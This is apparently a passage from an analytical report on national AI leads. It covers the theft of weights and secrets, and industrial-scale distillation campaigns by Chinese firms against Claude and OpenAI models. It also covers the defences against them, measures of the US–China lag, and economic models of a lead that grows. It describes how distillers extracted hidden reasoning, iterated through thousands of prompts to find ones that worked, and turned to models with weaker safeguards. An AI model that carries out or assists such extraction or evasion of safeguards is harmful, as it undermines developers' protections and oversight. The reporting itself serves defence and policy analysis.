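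People who change employers remember those experiments, including which ideas worked in small models and then failed in large ones. In mid-2025 Meta, whose models had fallen behind, recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. About nine months later it released Muse Spark, which scored 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In the previous nine weeks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released models scoring 155 to 157. Meta had also bought enormous numbers of chips, so recruitment explains only part of its recovery.

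Researchers who move between American companies do not change the American lead over China. A follower state gains only when researchers cross the border or someone steals what they know. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Ding had copied more than 1,000 files over about a year. According to a New York Times report, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum in 2023 and took details of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems that held its models.

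Stolen training methods can stay useful for longer than a stolen model, because a better method improves every model the follower builds afterwards. The follower still needs skilled engineers and enough chips to apply them. It is hard to say how common such thefts are, since the public learns only about those that someone detects and discloses. One atomic spy at Los Alamos, for example, escaped public notice for over 70 years.

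Followers also make discoveries independently, at lower cost than the leader, because they can see from a released product which approach works. Better security can reduce theft, but the leader can hinder independent discovery only by hiding that there is anything to discover.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model as soon as they have enough chips to run it. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers, and within days hobbyists had it running on laptops. But they could not learn from the weights how to train a successor, which takes the training code, the data, the records of failed experiments and a team that knows how to use them.

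A simple calculation shows how much theft could help a follower that learns nothing from the models it steals. Suppose its own models trail the leader's by seven months, and once a year it steals the leader's newest weights. Its lag falls to zero on the day of the theft and then grows by a month every month. After seven months the stolen model is no better than the follower's own, and the lag stays at seven months until the next theft. Over the whole year, the follower is about five months behind on average:

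((7 × 3.5) + (5 × 7)) / 12 ≈ 5

If a follower stole the leader's models every three months, its average lag would be a month and a half. Occasional theft would modestly reduce the leader's lead in model quality, while lasting access to the leader's servers would nearly eliminate it. A follower with fewer chips would still run fewer copies.

The calculation leaves out how the stolen model could help the follower's own research. The follower could use the model as a researcher. It could also distil from the model without restriction, because the leader would no longer control which outputs the follower could see.

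### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model (the teacher) many questions, saves its answers and trains another model (the student) to produce similar ones. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's work. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this legitimate but objects to companies distilling a competitor's models secretly, at large scale and through fraudulent accounts.

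Some of the clearest evidence that distillation works comes from DeepSeek's research on its own models. In January 2025 DeepSeek took a mid-sized model from Alibaba's Qwen family and trained it on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model. The resulting model solved 73 per cent of the problems from a difficult American mathematics contest. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly, by rewarding correct answers to practice problems, solved 47 per cent.

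DeepSeek could see all of its teacher model's output, including the step-by-step reasoning before each answer. Outsiders who distil from American models usually see only a summary of the models' reasoning. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks and found that those given the exact reasoning did better than those given summaries, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

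Distillation can't replace a follower's own AI industry. The follower needs a reasonably good model to start from and the chips to train it. It also needs a teacher model that is already better, so a follower that only distilled would always stay behind. But it can use distillation to get close and then continue with its own research.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used intermediaries that resell it. MiniMax generated most of the traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

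The numbers were much larger by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. One of them, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. There is no count of these transcripts.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
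| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |

These figures are minimums, and they come from the company that says it was copied. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, treats Anthropic's earlier counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much capability a company copied. Anthropic counted three million exchanges by Zhipu over ten days in June, but Zhipu used most of them to clean up text it had already collected.

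Some of the traffic came from customers' requests rather than deliberate attempts to generate training data. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, and the customers saw Claude's answers under the name of Moonshot's model, Kimi. DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers. Both companies saved exchanges for training.

Relying on the leader's model in this way can expose the follower's secrets. According to Anthropic, a Kimi user who probably had links to the Chinese military submitted data from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military sites. Requests that DeepSeek relayed contained working passwords for a Russian government database.

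Chinese companies also used Claude for engineering work. Alibaba used it for help with model architecture research and with the practice environments in which its models learn, and SenseTime used it to write distillation software and monitor training runs. This help may be as valuable as the copied answers, and it is harder to detect because a distiller's request to fix training code looks much like any other customer's.

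OpenAI reported similar trouble in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September. The report describes an operation that began by early July and tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The operators worked entirely through conversations with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

The American government made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory issued by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) on 8 September. The advisory names six companies, says they probably acted with the Chinese government's knowledge, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy.

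At least one part of the advisory needs correcting. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. But two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, and R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later that year, but the list still can't explain how DeepSeek built the original R1.

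### New defences

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced that new defences had sharply reduced this harvesting. Early evidence in its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that distillers now collect around 90 to 99 per cent less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the amount of extracted reasoning is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

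To protect its models, Anthropic shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and makes it harder to extract the rest by altering a conversation. It also tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can ban them together, and it can require users to prove their identity.

Cutting the number of exchanges that distillers collect by 90 per cent may not be enough to hold back followers. The exchanges in Anthropic's September report total about 190 million. A tenth of that is 19 million, more than the total that alarmed Anthropic in February. A hundredth is 1.9 million, still over twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its Qwen student. The comparison is rough, because many exchanges make poor training examples, but Anthropic found that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns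 collected. The defences will therefore hold back followers most if they also reduce the quality of what distillers collect.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, covers a similar mix of model training, detection and enforcement. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, O'Shei reports, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

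A low average success rate offers little protection if one method works reliably, because attackers can drop the methods that fail and use that one until the developer notices and blocks it. One company tried over 12,000 different requests on Claude, found that a few worked and built a larger campaign around those.

Distillers can also turn to a less protected company. Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable 5, gave up because of its safeguards, and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's staff chose those models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. A country's lead therefore depends partly on its least careful leading developer, unless its companies coordinate their defenses.

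Hiding a model's reasoning has a drawback for honest customers. O'Shei points out that the reasoning often contains the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong, so a customer who can't see it may notice a destructive mistake too late. A leader that hides more reasoning to protect its lead could make its own AI harder to supervise.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Anthropic claimed in February that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The three agencies go further and call distillation the core of the Chinese strategy. They refer to "significantly shorter AI development timelines", which could mean a saving of two months or two years. SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering achievements and warns that benchmark scores alone can't distinguish these achievements from the effects of distillation.

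The timing suggests that distillation is only part of the explanation. SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 points by January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Anthropic first counted 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, far fewer than for Moonshot or MiniMax. DeepSeek may have taken much more from other companies, and the agencies date its campaign to late 2024. But most of the recorded harvesting came later, and the gap had grown to about 9 points by November 2025.

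The evidence about Moonshot is better timed. According to the agencies, the company trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 scores 158 on Epoch AI's index, 5 points below Fable 5. One would expect a score this close if distillation had helped a great deal, but Moonshot could also have reached 158 by making most of the progress itself.

The defences introduced in 2026 could help to show how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. If distillation is the core of that progress, Chinese models should fall further behind as developers use up the data they have already collected. If the models keep pace, the developers' own research must account for more of the progress. The test will be imperfect, because chip shortages could also increase the lag and better attacks could restore the supply of data.

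Anthropic argues that fast Chinese progress does not prove that export controls on chips have failed, because some of that progress came from distilling American models, and distilling at scale takes advanced chips. This is reasonable, but it means that a leader can't rely on chip controls while selling unrestricted access to its models.

### How far behind the followers are

Published figures for the Chinese lag in AI seem to contradict one another:

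| Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index, April 2026 | Performance of the best American and Chinese models | 2.7% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to late 2025 | When American and Chinese models reached the same level | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best closed models and best open-weight models | 4 months on average, or 8 points |
| SCSP, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | 5 points |
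| Ahmed, November 2026 | Possible Chinese lag | Up to 9 months |

Stanford's figure, which Caixin Global (2026) reported as a sign that China had largely closed the gap, sounds much smaller than the others, but a small percentage can represent many months of progress. China Daily gave a similar figure of 3 per cent in October. On Epoch AI's index, the original GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. GPT-4 is only 16 per cent below GPT-5, although 29 months of rapid progress separate them. The 5 points between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 are also about 3 per cent, and at the recent pace they represent about four months.

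Percentages are misleading for a second reason when scores approach the maximum. Suppose one model gets 97 per cent of the steps in a task right and another gets 94 per cent. The weaker model makes twice as many mistakes. On a 20-step task where any mistake means failure, the stronger model succeeds 54 per cent of the time and the weaker one 29 per cent.

Estimates in months are easier to interpret, but they depend on the method. Developers release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's new model rarely has the same score as an earlier one from the leader. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three methods and prefers the third. An analyst can compare the follower's model with the leader's model that scored just above it, compare it with the one that scored just below it, or fit smooth lines through both sets of scores.

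Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how much the choice matters. It scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5 had scored 150 more than eight months earlier. When it came out, Kimi K2.6 was 6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, and three days later it was nearly 8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range is 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so the two overlap.

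The same problem explains an apparent inconsistency in the comparison of open models, whose weights anybody can download, with closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average gap at 8 points. But Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take seven months, not four. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are also about 8 points apart, came out eight and a half months apart. Both measurements can be right if progress comes in jumps. Just after a jump, a follower can be far behind in points even though the leader passed the follower's level only recently.

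The gap between open and closed models, unlike the gap between countries, shows how far behind the frontier a country with no leading AI developer is in the models it can run, because open-weight models are available to every government with enough chips. That lag was about four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had estimated in October 2025. The American lead over China averaged seven months over a different and longer period, when Chinese developers were sometimes much further behind. A lag of nine months, which Ahmed presents as a possibility, is therefore well within the range Epoch AI had already observed.

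Companies that secretly pass requests to Claude, an American model, could make Chinese models look better than they are. A tester who sent questions to Moonshot's own service might have received some answers from Claude. Epoch AI avoided this problem for several Chinese models by running them through other companies that host the downloaded weights, such as Fireworks and Together. But many ordinary users may have judged Kimi and DeepSeek partly by Claude's answers.

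All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview nine weeks before it released a model of the same class to the general public, and must have had the model for some time before the announcement. If an American company keeps a model private for three months and a Chinese company releases its models immediately, a public lag of four months means an actual lag of seven. Chinese companies have private models too, but a company that is behind has more reason to release its best work quickly. If the leader stopped releasing its best models, a follower could match everything on the market and wrongly conclude that it had caught up.

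### The falling cost of a given capability

A follower also benefits as older capabilities get cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two years.

This makes it easier for a follower with less computing power to match what the leader could do earlier. Suppose the leader has five times as much compute. Costs fall fivefold in about seven and a half months:

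12 × ln 5 / ln 13 ≈ 7.5

If the follower can use the same efficiency gains, it can then do as much work at the leader's old capability level as the leader could when that level was new. This delay is close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI reports for Chinese models, but that may be a coincidence. The 13-fold figure refers to the cost of using models, and training a new one has different costs.

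Falling costs do not close the gap at the frontier, because the leader's work gets cheaper too and the leader can spend the savings on harder tasks. They help followers most with abilities that require only a fixed level of skill. If finding a way into an old power station's control system takes a certain level of skill, a follower needs only that level, and more skill adds little. A leader with such an ability should expect others to be able to afford it within a year or two, unless the leader fixes the weakness first.

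Lower costs also bring in new followers. A state that could not afford the newest AI for its whole intelligence service may be able to afford last year's. The leader could therefore lose its advantage over many small states while staying well ahead of its main rival.

### Leaks when progress speeds up

The lags measured so far come from a period when companies sold their best models and progress was fast but not explosive. If AI began to automate its own development, a secret that took six months to reach the follower would be much more out of date when it arrived. Kokotajlo expects spying to speed up less than research, which is plausible for the slow parts of espionage, such as finding a disgruntled engineer and winning their trust.

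A spy who took three years to get a job at an AI company can still copy a model that the company finished this morning. Once the spy is in place, the follower's lag depends on how quickly the spy can get the file or idea out and whether the spy keeps access. When progress is faster, stolen models and ideas become outdated sooner, and lasting access is more valuable.

Cyber espionage was already getting faster in 2026. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group, probably working for the state, that used AI agents to set up phishing campaigns, steal data and rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. The human operators mainly chose targets and adjusted the system. The group targeted more than 20 organisations. It stole the development software for a vision system from a military drone maker and reverse-engineered it in several days. In a separate case, criminals using AI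 went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

None of these victims was a leading AI laboratory, which should be much harder to steal from. The leader would also defend its networks with better AI than the follower used to attack them. However, the groups in Anthropic's report used Claude, an American model. As long as the leader sells good models, its rivals' spies can use them too.

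The leader could stop selling its best models. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public could not use. Withholding a model therefore seems to work well against distillation, and it also keeps followers from learning that a new approach succeeds. But it does little to prevent theft of the weights. The leader's companies would also lose revenue that pays for chips, and its businesses and armed forces would get less experience with the best AI. If the leader shares the model with selected partners, as Anthropic did with more than 50 organisations, each partner becomes another possible source of leaks.

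A follower cut off from the leader's models would have to rely more on its own AI to rediscover what the leader knew. Whether it kept up would depend on how good that AI was when the leader closed access. If its models could already do most AI research, the follower would speed up too, though later and with fewer chips. Otherwise, only the leader would speed up.

Theft would help a follower most just as AI began to improve itself. Suppose the leader builds the first AI that can take over its research, which makes its progress ten times faster, and the follower needs seven more months to build its own. In that time the leader would make as much progress as it used to make in 70 months. If the follower instead stole the leader's AI after one month, and had enough chips to run it on the same scale, the leader would make only ten months' worth of progress before the follower's research sped up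 too. With a fifth as many chips, the follower would speed up less, and the gap would keep growing.

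## Economic models of when a lead grows or shrinks

A leading country whose economy kept growing faster than the others might become dominant without attacking anyone, because it could become too large for any other country to compete with. Tom Davidson tentatively explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), setting aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

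### Why accelerating growth widens a lead

When two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative size does not change. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's. If both grew at 3 per cent a year for a century, the American economy would still be about eight times as large.

Davidson expects growth to accelerate after AGI. Countries can already invest their output in more machines, but not in more workers. With AGI and capable robots they could do both, and the extra workers would produce more output to invest in still more workers. In the simplest version of the argument, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output:

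growth rate = k × output

Suppose the follower starts with an output of 100 and grows at 3 per cent a year, while the leader starts with 150 and grows at 4.5 per cent.

| Year | Follower's output | Leader's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 143 | 273 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 250 | 1,500 | 6 |
| 22 | 294 | 15,000 | 51 |

The follower stays 11 years behind, but the ratio rises because output grows by a larger factor in 11 years as growth speeds up. In the same way, a constant lead time in AI can produce a growing capability gap. Under the equation, the leader's output becomes infinite soon after year 22, so real growth would have to slow down before then. Davidson estimates that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to produce nearly everything, and thinks it could double in weeks at the limits of technology.

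The Industrial Revolution widened some gaps in this way. In 1800 output per person was roughly five times as high in Britain as in Mali, and today it is about 25 times as high, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models a similar process for AI, in which automation keeps getting cheaper, growth speeds up, and other economies follow the frontier at a fixed lag. But Mali is a poor guide to how a rival great power would fare. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology.

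### Trade and the need for half the world's output

The equation treats each country as a closed economy. If countries trade extensively, it applies to trading blocs instead, and the largest bloc grows fastest. The United States produces about 25 per cent of the world's output. If it stopped trading while all other countries continued to trade with each other, the rest of the world would have three times its output and, by the equation, would grow three times as fast. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world on its own.

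AGI might raise a country's share that far. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 per cent. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would rise to 73 per cent, and the same increase would give China two thirds. The comparison favours the claim, since Britain's rise took four centuries and never brought its share close to half.

An alliance could start from a stronger position. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent of world output. The bloc would lose this majority if Japan stayed out.

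Leaving the world market would also reduce a country's output, because no country can make everything it needs. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with 60 per cent of world output would keep that share. Isolation would do a leader less lasting harm if growth were faster. At 2 per cent growth, recovering the lost output would take about 55 years, but if output doubled every year, it would take 19 months.

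This assumes that the break hurts everyone equally. If the leader's output fell to a quarter and everyone else's only to a half, the leader's share would drop from 60 to 43 per cent, and the rest of the world would outgrow it. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more plausible than a sudden one. The leader might also threaten to separate in order to negotiate terms of trade that preserve its lead.

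### Why the leader would have to try

Davidson finds fairly convincing the objection that followers can copy technology more cheaply than the leader can invent it. The leader could try to prevent copying, but its companies would have good reason to sell their products abroad.

Suppose the leading country's output is 60 and the rest of the world's is 40. A sale abroad adds 10 to the leader's output and 20 to the rest of the world's, including the value of what foreign engineers learn from the product. The leader is richer, but its share of world output has fallen from 60 to 54 per cent. The company makes the sale for profit, regardless of its effect on the country's share. To grow faster than the rest of the world, the leader's government would have to ban many sales that make its own citizens richer.

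Much of the new industry might also grow outside the leading country. Most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would have strong reasons to work with foreign manufacturers. For example, an American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany. German firms might keep most of the gains if several AI companies competed for the business, but an AI company with a monopoly could keep most of them for itself.

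The Forethought essay therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. Davidson doubts that the United States would normally make this effort, because excluding other democracies would conflict with many American values and make Americans poorer in the short run. A small group that had seized power might do so, using obedient AI systems to control the economy. Davidson thinks the United States and its allies would be more likely to extend their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

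Members of such a bloc might worry that some of them would later outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a government could prevent a split within a single country. The first reply would not reassure everyone, because the United States produces almost half of this bloc's output and could outgrow its allies after even a modest rise in its share.

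Preventing diffusion could slow the leader down too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a world in which neither leading bloc can sustain accelerating progress alone, but both can when advances pass between them. It uses a reproduction number, like the one for epidemics. When the number is above 1, each round of advances sets off a larger one, and the connected blocs reach about 1.15. The scenario distinguishes between mechanisms and does not estimate how real blocs behave. But if it is roughly right, a leader that blocked this exchange could stop the feedback that sustains its own accelerating progress.

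### Making a temporary lead permanent

A leader that outgrew the rest of the world could still lose its advantage once its technology approached the limits of what is possible, because its growth would slow and others could catch up. Davidson suggests the leader could keep its advantage by claiming resources nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output might claim 90 per cent of the solar system's energy and keep it after others had matched its technology.

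If countries claimed space resources in proportion to their output, the leader would keep its share but not increase it. Its share would rise only if the first country into space could take nearly everything, and Davidson leaves open whether it could.

Even a single company might outgrow the world, though Davidson considers this unlikely. Suppose it had $1 trillion of factories and robots and nine months before a rival matched its AI. If this capital doubled every month, it would grow to $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion the rest of the world has now. If it doubled once a year, as Davidson expects soon after AGI, it would reach only $1.7 trillion. Davidson later judged the fast case more plausible, because the race would start at the end of a software intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be much better at designing robots.

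### Sytsma's three gaps

Davidson's argument treats output as a single quantity. Sytsma divides a lead into parts that can grow or shrink separately, and asks when they reinforce one another strongly enough to produce a decisive economic advantage. The RAND model follows a leader and a follower through three gaps:

- the technology gap, Δx, is how much more productive the leader's technology is;
- the deployment gap, Δz, is how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy;
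- the hardware gap, Δh, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI.

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so doubling the gap squares the ratio. With repeated doubling, a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then 16-fold, then 256-fold. Halving the gap reduces the ratio to its square root, so a 16-fold lead becomes fourfold and then twofold with repeated halving.

If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap, Δy, is the sum of the technology and deployment gaps, all measured in logs. A leader whose technology is twice as good and whose deployment gives it 1.5 times as much effective labour therefore has three times the follower's income. If investment responds slowly, the leader's income starts at about 2.2 times the follower's and approaches three times as the leader builds up capital.

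The three gaps change over time as follows:

change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The first term in each equation is a temporary head start that fades after 3 to 24 months. The min and max terms represent hardware scarcity. A leader learns only from the AI it has enough hardware to run, and its deployment slows when it wants to run more AI than its hardware allows.

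| Symbol | Meaning | Range tested | Main basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx | Whether a technology gap fades or feeds on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research becomes obsolete; for the top, estimates of a software explosion |
| λz | How fast a deployment gap fades | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap fades | −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times for chip plants and data centres |
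| β | How much wider use improves technology | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| μ | How much higher income speeds up hardware growth | 0.003 to 0.1 | Current spending up to wartime mobilisation |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware slows deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |

A λx of −0.14 means the technology gap halves about every five years if nothing else affects it. A positive λx means better technology helps the leader improve faster than the follower can copy.

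### When the gaps reinforce one another

A lead can grow even if λx is negative. Suppose hardware is plentiful, the head start is over, and the technology gap is 1. Better technology widens the deployment gap by ρ a year, while imitation shrinks the deployment gap at the rate λz. The two balance when the deployment gap reaches ρ divided by the size of λz. The leader then learns from its wider use of AI, which adds β times this amount to the technology gap each year. The lead grows if this gain is larger than the loss from diffusion, which is the size of λx. Multiplying both sides by the size of λz gives Sytsma's condition for a "development flywheel":

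βρ > λxλz

Both numbers on the right are negative, so their product is positive.

When hardware is scarce, better technology can't widen deployment directly. The loop has to run through income, because the leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AI and learns from it. With fast investment, the lead then grows if:

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Sytsma illustrates these conditions with several invented cases. In "scaling wall", all three gaps fade at 25 per cent a year and the feedback is weak (β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1). The product of β and ρ is 0.005, far below 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the lead fades, with each gap halving roughly every three to four years. In "development flywheel", the gaps fade at 20 per cent a year, but β and ρ are both 0.9. Their product is 0.81, far above 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the lead grows even though the technology spreads quickly and an AI worker is no more productive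 than a person.

A third case, "stable gap", has moderate feedback, and its result depends on the supply of hardware:

| Case | Hardware plentiful | Hardware scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625, so the lead fades | 0.0005 < 0.06, so it fades |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225, so the lead grows | 0.01 < 0.015, so it fades |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04, so the lead grows | 0.09 > 0.02, so it grows |

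With scarce hardware, the lead in "stable gap" takes more than 30 years to halve on the logarithmic scale. A shrinking lead can therefore last longer than most governments plan for.

The country with the best AI does not always win in this model. Suppose the leader's technology is 1.5 times as good, but the follower gets twice as much effective labour from deploying AI. With the flywheel's values and plentiful hardware, the follower's wider use would improve its technology fast enough to overtake the leader in about nine months. Sytsma does not simulate such a case, because every head start in the simulations favours the same side. Yet China could be in this position if it had worse AI models but used them in more factories. Sytsma acknowledges the possibility and suggests that success in deployment and infrastructure might be enough for a decisive advantage.

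### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing most values at random from their ranges. The runs covered four lengths of head start and both fast and slow investment. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
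| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

The lead fades in about a fifth of runs, however long the head start is. The strength of the feedback determines whether the lead grows, and the head start affects only how large the lead is when feedback starts to dominate. Slow investment delays the lead's growth but doesn't reverse it.

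In the middle group, the leader's income after 20 years is on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's. These leads count as growing in the model, but most would make little practical difference for two decades.

A 100-fold gap is an extreme result, because a leader that started level with the follower would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years to reach it. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper on whether AI will separate rich and poor countries as industrialisation did, cites an estimate that growth would reach 45 per cent a year if AI could do all human tasks. If the leader grew that fast while the follower grew at 2 per cent, the gap would reach 100-fold in 13 years.

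The same paper's estimates for AI that replaces only some human labour are far lower. The highest is a total increase in output of 45 per cent over ten years. If the leader got all of that increase and the follower got none, the leader would be 1.45 times as rich. An enormous economic lead therefore depends on nearly complete automation.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive λx. Another 80 did so by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two by the development flywheel alone. The flywheel's feedback is usually strong enough, since about 86 per cent of random draws with a negative λx from Sytsma's ranges satisfy βρ > λxλz, but the leader usually runs short of hardware first. Its progress then depends on how fast it can buy more.

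Runs with a positive λx also tended to reach a 100-fold gap sooner. The median run took about ten years and the fastest about three, while the median run without a positive λx took 14.5 years.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

Sytsma presents the results as the range of outcomes the model can produce, not as a forecast. The percentages depend heavily on which values the simulation draws. It draws λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 62 per cent of the runs start with a positive λx, meaning that the leader's technology gap reinforces itself. Any positive λx makes the lead grow in the model, because within the chosen ranges λz is never positive and β and ρ are never negative.

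One can undo this choice approximately. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those, or 78 per cent, reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did, or about 5 per cent. The overall share then depends on how likely one thinks a positive λx is:

| Assumed chance that λx is positive | Share of runs reaching a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
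| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5%, as in the simulations | 51% |
| 90% | 70% |

These figures are not probabilities either, because they keep Sytsma's ranges for everything else, including β and ρ, which have no historical precedent.

The most important number is therefore λx, which the model takes as given. It is the rate at which the leader widens the gap by using its existing technology to improve that technology, minus the rate at which the follower closes the gap by copying. If self-improvement widened the gap by 30 per cent a year and copying closed it by 35 per cent, λx would be −0.05. If better secrecy cut the copying rate to 20 per cent, λx would be 0.10.

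Evidence from 2026 does not settle whether the balance is positive. A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that feedback in AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but is getting stronger. Even a self-sustaining loop would not guarantee a positive λx if followers could copy the leader's results quickly, as Chinese developers have often done so far.

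*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models research and diffusion separately. The follower does its own research and also absorbs about 11 per cent of the capability gap each month. It starts six months behind, with 81 per cent of its progress coming from diffusion. If the leader stopped, the follower would catch up in under eight months at its initial speed, but diffusion weakens as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months. With as much compute as the leader, the follower would need only 4.4 months. Diffusion brings a follower close to the frontier, but its own research determines how quickly it closes the remaining gap. Gan takes the six- and 12-month figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they illustrate the mechanism and do not measure any real country.

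The top of Sytsma's range for λx is also doubtful. Sytsma supposes that automated AI research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. With software progress at 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale, the leader's additional growth is:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

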